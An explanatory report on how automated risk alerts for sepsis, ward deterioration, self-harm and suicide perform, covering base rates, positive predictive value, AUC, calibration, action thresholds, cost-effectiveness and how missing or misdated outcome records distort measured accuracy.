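# Human review of automated risk alerts: false positives and missing data in clinical and mental health monitoring

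## What a risk alert is and how its errors are counted

A risk alert is a message that software sends to staff when a person's records or writings suggest that the person may soon come to harm. The harm may be sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a sudden collapse on a hospital ward, self-harm or suicide. Staff must then judge whether the alert is right and whether to act on it. Many alerts are wrong, and the software also misses many people who come to harm.

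Most US hospitals now run software of this kind. In 2024, 71% of acute care hospitals outside the federal system used predictive AI within their electronic health records, and 92% of those used it to predict how inpatients would fare (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Several health systems also estimate suicide risk from patients' records, including the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US military, and Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital operator (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*). *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that scan students' messages, documents or browsing and send school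 administrators the student's name with the worrying content. Ten of the companies reported using AI to flag activity, and twelve reported monitoring around the clock. In May 2026, OpenAI started an optional ChatGPT feature that notifies a person the user has chosen when the chatbot detects a serious safety risk, according to NPR (2026). NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

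### From the record to the bedside

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert from start to finish on four general wards at Stanford Hospital in California. Staff enter vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes as part of ordinary record-keeping. Every 15 minutes, software takes 31 clinical measures from the record and computes a risk score between 0 and 100. The score, a commercial product called the Epic Deterioration Index, rises with the predicted risk that the patient will need the hospital's rapid response team, move to intensive care, suffer a cardiopulmonary arrest or die.

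The hospital tested how well the score predicted events 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of its own patients, and set the alert threshold at 65. When a patient's score reaches 65, the nurse and physician both receive a message to hold a short structured discussion, a "huddle", and go through a checklist of possible reasons for decline. They are to consider preventive steps but do not have to take any. Over 22 months, 771 of 9,896 patients, or about one in thirteen, reached the threshold during their stay.

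At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California, automated risk alerts go first to specially trained nurses who work remotely. Kaiser Permanente says its software scans almost 100 elements of each patient's record every hour for signs that the patient may decline in the next 12 hours. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes the review procedure. A remote nurse reads the chart and decides whether to call the rapid response nurse at the hospital, who has three hours from the alert to assess the patient and consult the physician. The clinical team then agrees a plan with the patient and family, which may mean more treatment or respecting a wish for less. Nurses handle more than 16,000 alerts a year across the 21 hospitals, or about 44 a day in total.

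### Score, alert, judgement and intervention

The risk alert process has four separate steps, and each can occur without the next, though people often speak of "the AI" as if it did all of them.

A score is a number for how likely a named event is within a stated period. A model can produce scores that nobody sees. In silent testing, for example, it runs on live records but sends no alerts, so that the team can first measure how well it performs. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports a silent test at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Over 296 days, the model produced 115,905 predictions about 77,973 patients.

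An alert also needs a threshold and a recipient. In schools and chatbots, a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) may replace the score, and staff may never see a number. Crossing the threshold does not guarantee a message. Patients reached Kaiser's threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays, but that count, from AHRQ, includes comparison hospitals that were not running the programme.

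Human review, in the strict sense, means that a trained person examines the alert and can dismiss it before anything happens to the patient. The Kaiser nurse who reads the chart does this. At Stanford, the treating nurse and physician examine the alert themselves. O'Daffer and colleagues found that only six of the 14 school monitoring companies reported having a human review team, so school staff are the first people to look at many alerts.

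An intervention is anything done to or for the flagged person, from a phone call to treatment, a police visit or detention. Evidence about one of the four does not carry over to the others. A model can rank patients well while its alerts change nothing on the ward, and a programme with a mediocre score can still help if its alerts lead staff to check on patients at the right moment. Gallo and colleagues note that their study measured the model, alert and shared routine as a package and could not isolate the score's contribution.

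### An example with 100,000 people

Suppose a system monitors 100,000 people, of whom 500 have the event within the stated period. It flags half of those 500 and 5% of the others. The figures are invented but close to those of real suicide-risk models.

| | Event occurs | No event | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 250 (true positives) | 4,975 (false positives) | 5,225 |
| No alert | 250 (false negatives) | 94,525 (true negatives) | 94,775 |
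| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The base rate is how common the event is in the monitored group: 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the system flags, here 250 out of 500, or 50%. Specificity is the share of people without the event whom the system does not flag, here 94,525 out of 99,500, or 95%.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. Of the system's 5,225 alerts, 250 are true, so its PPV is 4.8%. A reviewer would open about 21 cases to find one person who goes on to have the event.

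Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity and specificity are calculated from people's outcomes, which nobody knows when the alert arrives. PPV is calculated among people who triggered an alert, and a nurse or counsellor who receives an alert knows that the person is in that group. A specificity of 95% means that 5% of the people without the event get a false alert. People who confuse specificity with PPV commonly misread this as meaning that 5% of alerts are false. In the table, about 95% of alerts are false because people without the event so greatly outnumber people with it.

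Accuracy, the share of people whom the system classifies correctly, is of little use here. The system in the table classifies 94,775 people correctly, an accuracy of 94.8%. A system that never raised an alert would have a higher accuracy, 99.5%, even though it would find nobody.

An alert with a low PPV can still be useful. In the table, the average person has a 0.5% risk and a flagged person has a 4.8% risk, nearly ten times as high. That may well justify having a nurse read the person's chart, but it is a much weaker reason to send the police to their home. The bottom row of the table matters as much, because half of all the people who have the event are among the 94,775 with no alert, and someone who reviews only alerts will never see them.

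Goklish and colleagues found similar proportions in a real case when they applied a model to past records of 26,896 emergency department visits at an Indian Health Service facility in the US southwest. A suicide attempt or death followed within 90 days of 102 visits (0.4%). With the threshold set to flag roughly the top 5% of scores, sensitivity was 43%, specificity 95.5% and PPV 3.5%. With a lower threshold that flagged roughly the top quarter, sensitivity rose to 78%, specificity fell to 75% and PPV fell to 1.2%. The lower threshold would catch about 36 more of the 102 visits and add about 5,500 false alerts. The sensitivity figures are rough because the 102 visits came from only 55 patients. At the higher threshold, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 29% to 57%.

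Errors are harder to count once staff act on alerts. If a nurse responds to an alert and prevents a collapse, the patient has no event, and the alert counts as a false positive. An alert can also cause the event it predicts. At Stanford, a move to intensive care is one of the events the score predicts, so an alert that prompts a cautious transfer would count as correct. Walsh and colleagues warn that a model's performance is difficult to assess once it prompts interventions, which is a strong reason to test it silently beforehand.

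### Ranking people and estimating their risk

Everything in the table depends on one threshold. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the share of people without the event who get a false alert, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the 500 with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the 99,500 without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

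The model that Goklish and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.83, which is good for this field, but more than 96% of its alerts at the higher threshold were false. Some researchers have concluded that AUC is misleading when events are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUC measures how well a model ranks people, whether the event is rare or common. They accept that AUC leaves a lot out, and hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Both views are compatible with the practical risk that a hospital buys a system because of its AUC and learns its PPV only after nurses start responding to the alerts.

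AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are correct. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 doesn't change the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. A patient with a 40% risk would then have a predicted risk of 0.4%.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates, which AUC does not measure. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of people a 1% risk, about 1 in 100 of them should have the event. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, compared several suicide-risk models on records of 25.8 million mental health visits. Two of the models had almost identical AUCs for predicting suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist. A fairly simple regression scored 0.848, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored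 0.846. Among visits in the top 1% of scores, the regression predicted an average risk of 14.9%, but attempts followed 10.4% of the visits. The random forest predicted 10.9%, and attempts followed 11.1%.

A clinic can tolerate the regression's error if it only wants to know whom to phone first. But it would overstate the danger by about two fifths if it quoted the percentage to a patient or relied on it to justify an intervention.

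Poor calibration often has a simple cause, such as a training sample in which the outcome is much more common than in live use. The Vanderbilt team trained its model on a research sample in which one patient in five had attempted suicide, because a realistic sample would have contained too few attempts to learn from. In live use, an attempt followed roughly one prediction in 900. As the team had expected, the predicted risks were inaccurate for the first five months, and it used the outcomes from those months to correct later predictions.

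A risk threshold can be taken literally only if the model is well calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Surgeons who perform extensive surgery whenever the estimated risk is 10% or more are accepting up to nine unneeded operations for each needed one. If the true risk at a predicted 10% is 3%, they are unknowingly accepting up to about 32. Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing a threshold by maximising a statistic, because the choice is a medical decision about which error does more harm.

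### Two sources of error

Some of the errors in the table begin in the data, because models are trained on recorded outcomes and records are incomplete. In earlier work, the Vanderbilt researchers checked patient charts and could confirm only 58% of the suicide attempts marked by an older set of diagnosis codes. Their live study excluded death by suicide as an outcome to predict because the medical centre had no cause-of-death data across its sites. Records can also lack current information about the patient. At the facility that Goklish and colleagues studied, every emergency patient was supposed to answer a short suicide-risk questionnaire, but 37% of visits had no documented result.

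Other errors come from an institution's choices about where to run a model, what threshold to set, who receives the alerts and what they are expected to do. The Vanderbilt model ranked patients well by their risk of attempting suicide in the general adult hospital (AUC 0.84), but barely better than guessing in the centre's psychiatric service (AUC 0.54). Walsh and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that risk factors that stand out on a general ward are common among psychiatric patients, and that psychiatric treatment may itself prevent the attempts the model predicts.

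Even when detection works, choices about delivery can cause a missed alert. ChatGPT's notification feature works only if the user has already named a contact, but in September 2026 NPR found that its reporter and several other users had never seen a prompt to name one. The feature also did not work in voice conversations. A month later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported failures in OpenAI's separate alerts for parents of teenagers.

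## Why most alerts about rare events are false

In the example of 100,000 people, about 95% of the alerts were false because so few people had the event. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how strongly the PPV depends on the base rate.

### Bayes' rule for alerts

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. For an alert, the rule is:

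odds after the alert = odds before the alert × positive likelihood ratio

The positive likelihood ratio is how many times more often the system flags people with the event than people without it:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The system in the example flags 50% of people with the event and 5% of the others, so the ratio of the two rates is 10. Before an alert, the odds that a person will have the event are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. An alert multiplies the odds by 10, to 10 to 199. As a probability, that is 10 ÷ 209, or 4.8%, which is the system's PPV.

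The starting odds depend on the people being monitored, so a system with the same ratio at a given threshold can produce mostly true alerts in one group and almost entirely false ones in another. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) used published one-year rates to calculate the PPV of a hypothetical algorithm in several groups. The table below shows the results with the ratio held at 10; the last column follows from the PPV.

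| Event within one year | Base rate | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20 |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 5 |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 1.4 |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 0.5 |

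Better software can still produce mostly false alerts when events are rare. At a base rate of 0.5%, a system that catches half the events needs a specificity of 99.75% for half its alerts to be true. At a specificity of 95%, even a system that caught every event would have a PPV of only 9%. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, cite a more extreme case. With 20 suicides per 100,000 people, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of about 2%.

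A shorter prediction period also lowers the PPV, because fewer events happen in a month than in a year. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of people discharged from a psychiatric hospital return to hospital for self-harm within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. For a system with a likelihood ratio of 20, the PPV falls from 58% over a year to 30% over four weeks. A service deciding whom to contact this week needs the short-term prediction, even though a larger share of its alerts are false.

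### Why a high AUC does not prevent this

The AUC gives the group with the event and the group without it equal weight, whatever their sizes. If the number of people without the event grows tenfold, and the added people resemble those already there, the AUC stays the same but the number of false alerts also grows tenfold.

The best model that Shortreed and colleagues tested had almost the same AUC for visits to mental health specialists (0.858) as for mental health visits to general medical providers (0.847). A suicide attempt followed 0.65% of the specialist visits within 90 days, but only 0.33% of the general ones. With the threshold set to flag the top 1% of scores, the PPV was 11.1% for specialist visits but only 7.2% for general visits, even though the model identified a larger share of the attempts in the general setting (22% against 18%). Suicide deaths were rarer than attempts, following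 0.023% of specialist visits. Spittal and colleagues give a PPV of 0.3% for the study's model of suicide deaths.

The AUC also summarises the whole ranking, whereas an alert system uses only the top of it. Kitchen and colleagues trained models on the records of 1.65 million people in Maryland, 1,944 of whom had died by suicide. They varied the training data from one comparison patient per suicide up to the full sample, and tested every model on data with the original proportions. Among hospital patients, the AUC did not change significantly, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.045 to 0.246. The full hospital sample contained one suicide for every 436 living patients, against about one in 7,000 people in the general population, so the PPVs would be lower in ordinary use.

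Researchers can hide the problem by testing a model on equal numbers of cases (people who had the event) and controls (people who did not). The starting odds are then 1 to 1, and a system with a ratio of 10 has a PPV of 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. Spittal and colleagues list a 2023 study by Edgcomb and colleagues of 600 children in emergency departments, 47% of whom were self-harm cases. The model's PPV was 90%. At a base rate of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 18%.

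Case-control studies can also inflate sensitivity, because the controls may be unrealistically easy to tell apart from the cases. One study in the review compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people, a distinction that clinics rarely need software to make.

### What 53 studies of suicide prediction found

Spittal and colleagues searched eight databases up to April 2025 for studies of machine learning models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They included 53 studies, which covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases. Thirty-six studies followed a defined group of people through their records (cohort studies), and 17 compared cases with controls. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the top 5% of scores. They calculated every positive predictive value (PPV) from the average base rates in the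 cohort studies: 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for either.

| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% (3–14%) |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% (11–24%) |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% (5–15%) |
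| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% (9–26%) |

In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die, and between 83% and 94% of alerts were false. The case-control studies reported much higher sensitivity and AUC, but once Spittal and colleagues applied a realistic base rate, their positive predictive value (PPV) for self-harm was no better than in the cohort studies.

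PPVs may be lower in live systems than the pooled estimates. A base rate of 0.7% for suicide is high for a general health service, and three of the largest US studies in the review, each predicting suicide within 90 days of a visit, had PPVs of 0.3%. The research was also of poor quality. Spittal and colleagues judged three studies to be at low risk of bias and 26 at high risk, and could not tell for the other 24. Only 19 of the 53 studies described how they handled missing data.

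They conclude that the algorithms predict no better than the risk scales clinicians have used for decades, and are too inaccurate to screen patients or to choose who receives intensive treatment. They propose offering every patient treated for self-harm an assessment and aftercare instead.

The finding that most alerts are false is well supported, because it follows from the low base rates and would hold even if the models improved greatly. The comparison with older scales is weaker, because it relies on earlier research into those scales, and most of the new models were not tested against an older scale in the same patients. The pooled figures also depend on the choice of threshold. When the event is rare, a system that flags 5% of people has a specificity of about 95% regardless of how well it predicts the event.

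*A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools* (Cockburn and Large, 2025) gives figures for OxSATS, an online calculator that estimates the risk of suicide within 12 months for people who come to hospital after self-harm. At a threshold of 2%, it had a sensitivity of 43%, a specificity of 81% and a PPV of 2.5%, compared with 45%, 84% and 3.7% in a 1983 study by Pokorny. Fazel, Runeson and colleagues, who developed OxSATS, object in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools* that these figures depend on the threshold, and that sensitivity was 82% at the main threshold in their own validation. They consider calibration more important. Their objection shows that OxSATS need not miss most suicides, but a lower threshold does not improve the PPV, because it catches more suicides by flagging more people, most of whom will not die by suicide.

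*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a second large review, reached a more hopeful conclusion from similarly weak research. It examined 167 models and rated every development study at high risk of bias. Researchers had tested only 14 of the models on new data. Developers had artificially balanced the training data for 41 models, which inflates predicted risks, and had corrected the predictions for only one of them. Yet the review identified five models that predicted well on new data, including OxMIS, a tool for people with severe mental illness that a member of the review team helped to develop. Seyedsalehi and colleagues assessed whether a model ranks people well and gives accurate percentages, while Spittal and colleagues assessed whether a high-risk label picks out the right people. When the event is rare, a model can rank people well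 and give accurate percentages but still be poor at picking out the right people.

### When a mostly false alert is worth acting on

Whether a positive predictive value (PPV) of 5% is too low depends on how staff respond to the alert. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a low PPV may be acceptable if the high-risk label does no harm and the action it triggers has other benefits.

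Let p be a person's risk of the event. Acting on someone who would have had the event does an amount of good, B. Acting on someone who would not have had it does an amount of harm, H, measured in the same units. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Dividing both sides by B and by (1 − p) gives p ÷ (1 − p) > H ÷ B. In words, the odds of the event must be greater than the ratio of harm to benefit. Written as a probability, the action threshold p* is

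p* = H ÷ (H + B)

If a phone call to someone in danger does 50 times as much good as a needless call does harm, then B is 50H and p* is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If forced admission to a psychiatric hospital does only twice as much good when it is needed as harm when it is not, then B is 2H and p* is 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%. Both ratios are illustrative, and a service would have to justify its own ratios.

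With these values, a PPV of 4.8% is high enough to justify a phone call but far too low to justify forced admission. Combining the two formulas gives the likelihood ratio a system needs to justify each action. At a base rate of 0.5%, this is about 4 for the call and about 100 for the admission. The pooled likelihood ratios in the review by Spittal and colleagues range from 6.5 to 9.9.

A human reviewer could in principle supply the missing evidence. To raise a 4.8% risk to 33%, the review itself would need a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is high, based on information the model had not already used. Fazel and colleagues know of only one study of clinicians' own judgements of suicide risk after self-harm. It found an AUC of 0.54 over 12 months, barely better than guessing.

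PPV is also an average over everyone flagged, and people just above the threshold have a lower risk than those far above it. In the specialist visits that Shortreed and colleagues studied, suicide attempts followed about 11% of visits in the top 1% of the best model's scores, but only about 4% of visits in the next 4%. A service that flagged the whole top 5% would see a PPV of nearly 6%, which doesn't match the rate in either group. For a costly or intrusive action, staff should compare p* with the individual's predicted risk, provided the model is well calibrated.

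Cockburn and Large doubt that services would match their response to the score. They ran eight invented patients through OxSATS. A 54-year-old man who regretted an impulsive overdose taken during a marital separation scored 3.0%. The highest score, 7.7%, went to a man with schizophrenia who had stopped his medication. Both scores are above the illustrative threshold for a call and far below the one for forced admission. Cockburn and Large fear that cautious clinicians would feel obliged to admit such patients, even against their will.

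*The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models*, a reply to Cockburn and Large, argues that they confuse a prediction with the decision that follows it. In its view, a prediction should be accurate, a decision should be fair and suited to the patient, and misuse of an accurate score is a reason to specify its proper use. This distinction fits the formula, in which p comes from the model while H and B come from the action. But a worried clinician may still misuse a score despite the distinction, and both sides rely more on argument than on observation of how clinicians use the scores.

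They also disagree about the value of B for admission. Cockburn and Large write that hospitalisation does not prevent suicide and may even increase the risk, while Fazel and colleagues think it may prevent suicide in an acute crisis. If admission does no good, B is zero and p* is 100%, so no prediction could justify admission.

A low score needs the same care, because B should include every benefit of an action. Another invented patient, a 22-year-old man with hallucinations who had cut his wrists, scored 0.3%. He needs a full assessment for a possible psychotic illness whatever his risk of suicide.

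### Are suicide models accurate enough to be worth their cost?

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) replaced rough values for harm and benefit with estimates of financial costs and health effects. They simulated a population of US adults with a primary care doctor, in which 15 people per 100,000 die by suicide each year and about 175 attempt it. Everyone the model flags has a short extra appointment, which costs $76, and is then offered one of two interventions. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls costs $96 a year and cuts suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment, costs $1,088 and cuts attempts by 53%.

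Ross and colleagues considered a programme cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. At a specificity of 95%, a model needed a sensitivity of at least 17% to justify the calls and 36% to justify CBT. The corresponding PPVs for suicide attempts were 0.8% and 1.7%. Three published models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at that specificity, so all three met the threshold for the calls, but only the model with 48% sensitivity met it for CBT.

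Such low thresholds are normal in preventive medicine. Ross and colleagues point out that US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%. Most of those people would not have had a stroke that year either.

If the model has a sensitivity of 25%, the programme's calls would still lower the suicide rate by only about 0.5 per 100,000 people a year, or 3%, because the model misses most people at risk and the calls help only some of those it finds.

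The favourable result also depends on how much a health system will pay. If it will pay only $50,000 per healthy year, the required sensitivity for the calls rises from 17% to 57%, and none of the three models reached 57%. The analysis also leaves out staff training and the cost of connecting a model to clinical records.

Ross and colleagues also assumed that 99.4% of people would accept the calls and 89.9% would accept CBT, based on trials with military personnel who had suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide. At 50% acceptance, the required sensitivity for the calls rose to 25%.

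The most doubtful assumption is that the interventions work for people a model flags. The estimates of benefit come mostly from patients who had sought emergency care, often after a suicide attempt. If the benefit is half as large as assumed, the required sensitivity doubles, to 34% for the calls and 74% for CBT. If there is no benefit, no level of accuracy is enough. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown a benefit in outpatients approached by a health system, and recommended pilot studies rather than large-scale use.

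The following year, a trial led by Gregory Simon of Kaiser Permanente Washington provided evidence on such outpatients. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) covers 18,882 outpatients at four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. According to the protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the researchers found these patients through their health records and automatically assigned them to one of three groups. The first continued with usual care. They offered the second group care management, with regular risk checks and help staying in treatment. They offered the third group online training in four skills for coping with distress, with encouraging messages from a coach.

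Only 31% of the patients offered care management and 39% of those offered skills training took an active part. Over 18 months, care management made no detectable difference to self-harm (hazard ratio 1.07, 97.5% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.37). The rate of self-harm was 29% higher among patients offered skills training than among those in usual care (hazard ratio 1.29, interval 1.02 to 1.64).

The trial is an imperfect test of the cost analysis, because a questionnaire identified the patients and most of the contact was through online messages, not phone calls. The evidence of harm is also modest, because the interval only just excludes no effect and the increase in severe self-harm was not statistically significant. Even so, the result suggests that a cheap, low-intensity offer can cause harm. If an offer makes self-harm more likely among the people it is meant to help, B is negative,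 and a more accurate model would only direct the harmful offer to them more efficiently.

Patients who started a programme and left within three months had the highest rate of self-harm, and those who actively declined had the lowest, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). Patients sorted themselves into these groups, so the pattern cannot prove that leaving early caused harm. Simon concluded from it that a team sending messages without real-time feedback cannot know how a patient is receiving them, and should stop contacting patients who find them unhelpful.

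## Errors in the outcomes a model learns from

Every PPV and sensitivity given so far depends on a count of who had the event. Developers take that count from labels, the outcomes that a hospital, coroner or billing office recorded. They use these labels both to train the model and to test it, so the test can miss a fault that the model has learned from them.

During training, software adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. If some events go unrecorded, the scores estimate something other than the true risk:

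chance of a recorded event = chance of the event × chance that someone records it

Suppose two patients each have a 4% risk of attempting suicide. One attends a clinic often, and staff would record three in four attempts by patients like her. The other rarely attends, and staff would record one in four. A model trained on many such patients will estimate the first patient's risk at 3% and the second's at 1%. More data of the same kind won't correct this error, and testing the model against the same labels will make both estimates appear accurate. If staff missed the same share of attempts in every patient, the estimates would be too low, but the order of patients by risk wouldn't change.

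### Suicides and attempts missing from the record

*Ascertainment of Patient Suicides by Veterans Affairs Facilities* (Palframan and colleagues, 2021) found that local staff at the US veterans' health service had reported only 3,667 (32.9%) of the 11,148 suicides between 2013 and 2017 among veterans who had recently used the service. McCarthy cites this finding in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the service.

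The VA finds the other deaths through the National Death Index, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles from the death records of every state. The VA and the Department of Defense search the index for veterans and read the cause of death from the certificate. The index usually appears 11 months after the year ends, and a long review follows, according to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*. The VA's September 2019 report covered deaths only up to the end of 2017. When the pandemic began in 2020, the VA could monitor site reports in near real time but needed death certificates for a full answer, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *2022 National Veteran Suicide Prevention Annual Report* (2022).

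The wait is worthwhile because the suicides staff report differ from the ones they miss. Palframan and colleagues found that staff were more likely to report the deaths of younger veterans, those with known clinical risk factors and those seen recently. They were less likely to report deaths by poisoning. A model trained only on site reports would mostly learn to recognise patients staff already knew to be at risk.

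Death certificates also miss some suicides. Researchers often estimate that official figures understate suicide by 10% to 30%, according to *How many people die by suicide each year?*, a review covering 71 countries. Without a note or other evidence of intent, an official may record an overdose, a drowning or a single-occupant car crash as an accident or as undetermined. *Hidden suicides*, which focuses on England and Wales, reports that from around 1990 to 2005 the share of accidental-death verdicts by coroners in England doubled and suicide verdicts fell correspondingly. Records and death certificates both capture poisonings poorly, so linking the two will not recover all the poisonings that staff miss.

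There is no equivalent of the death index for suicide attempts that people survive. Researchers usually rely on diagnosis codes, which miss many attempts, and the share missed varies between settings and populations, according to *Suicide attempt risk in autism*.

Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, describe how hard it was to count suicide attempts within a single institution. They followed a team at GGzE, a mental health provider in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, that was building a model to predict whether inpatients would attempt or die by suicide within a month. Clinicians were supposed to enter every incident in a reporting system, while the medical director's office kept a separate register of severe incidents only. The two counts differed. The team included all incidents, which gave the model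 more examples, but clinical experts thought even that number was too low.

Some incidents were probably missing because of lapses in reporting. Others were missing because it was unclear whether they counted. GGzE's definition required some intention to die, and a clinician can't always tell whether a patient who hurt herself wanted to die or to relieve distress.

The team then used software to search clinicians' daily notes for unreported incidents. It found many notes about suicide but could not distinguish actual incidents from phrases such as "not feeling suicidal" or from a template question about whether the patient had expressed suicidality that day. Reading the notes by hand took three days for a small dataset. The team eventually asked for a tick box for suicide incidents in the institution's next record system. GGzE has not yet used the model in patient care.

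Newer software may make the search easier. A large language model extracted information from the notes of more than 93,000 patients as accurately as physicians who reviewed records by hand, according to CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis*. However, the study concerned sepsis, which can be identified without judging intent, and software can't find attempts that were never recorded.

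### How missing events distort a test

The system in the example of 100,000 people raised 5,225 alerts and caught 250 of 500 events. The table shows how it would appear to perform if the institution learned of only a third of the events.

| | All events recorded | A third recorded, evenly | A third recorded, mostly among flagged people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recorded events | 500 | 167 | 167 |
| Recorded events with an alert | 250 | 83 | 125 |
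| Measured PPV | 4.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Measured sensitivity | 50% | 50% | 75% |

With even recording, the system works as well as before, but two thirds of its true alerts now count as false. The measured PPV of 1.6% is below the 2% at which a phone call was worth making in the earlier illustration, so a service could abandon a useful alert because of gaps in its own records.

In the last column, the institution learns of half the events among flagged people but only a sixth of those among everyone else. A similar pattern is likely if staff mainly report the suicides of patients with known risk factors, since a model tends to flag the same patients. The measured PPV is still too low, but the measured sensitivity is now far too high, because the events the system missed are also the least likely to be recorded.

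Outcome labels can also have the wrong date. Clinicians may enter the code for a suicide attempt again at visits long after the attempt. Bentley, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes*, warn that this can inflate a model's measured performance. The model appears to predict a new attempt when it has only found the old one in the patient's history.

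### Stand-ins for sepsis

No test confirms sepsis, so developers label past patients with a formal definition or with billing codes. Three definitions are common in the US:

- Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, requires signs that clinicians suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and a worsening score for organ function.
- SEP-1, the basis of hospital quality reporting, combines organ dysfunction with at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate.
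- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for public health surveillance, requires a culture, organ dysfunction and usually at least four days of antibiotics.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model against three definitions of sepsis in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They had trained the model on the health system's earlier patients, using the Sepsis-3 definition to label cases.

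| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC | PPV | Median warning before onset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

With the same model and patients, the PPV was nearly twice as high under Sepsis-3 as under the Adult Sepsis Event. The AUC was highest under SEP-1, but the PPV was lower than under Sepsis-3, largely because fewer than half as many visits met the SEP-1 definition. A hospital that compares two vendors' accuracy figures without checking their sepsis definitions may mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in model performance.

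Even within one definition, the rule for timing an outcome's onset can affect a model's measured performance. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared several types of model under three interpretations of when sepsis begins according to Sepsis-3. The interpretation used changed the AUC by up to 6%, while the best model outperformed the others by 1% to 5%.

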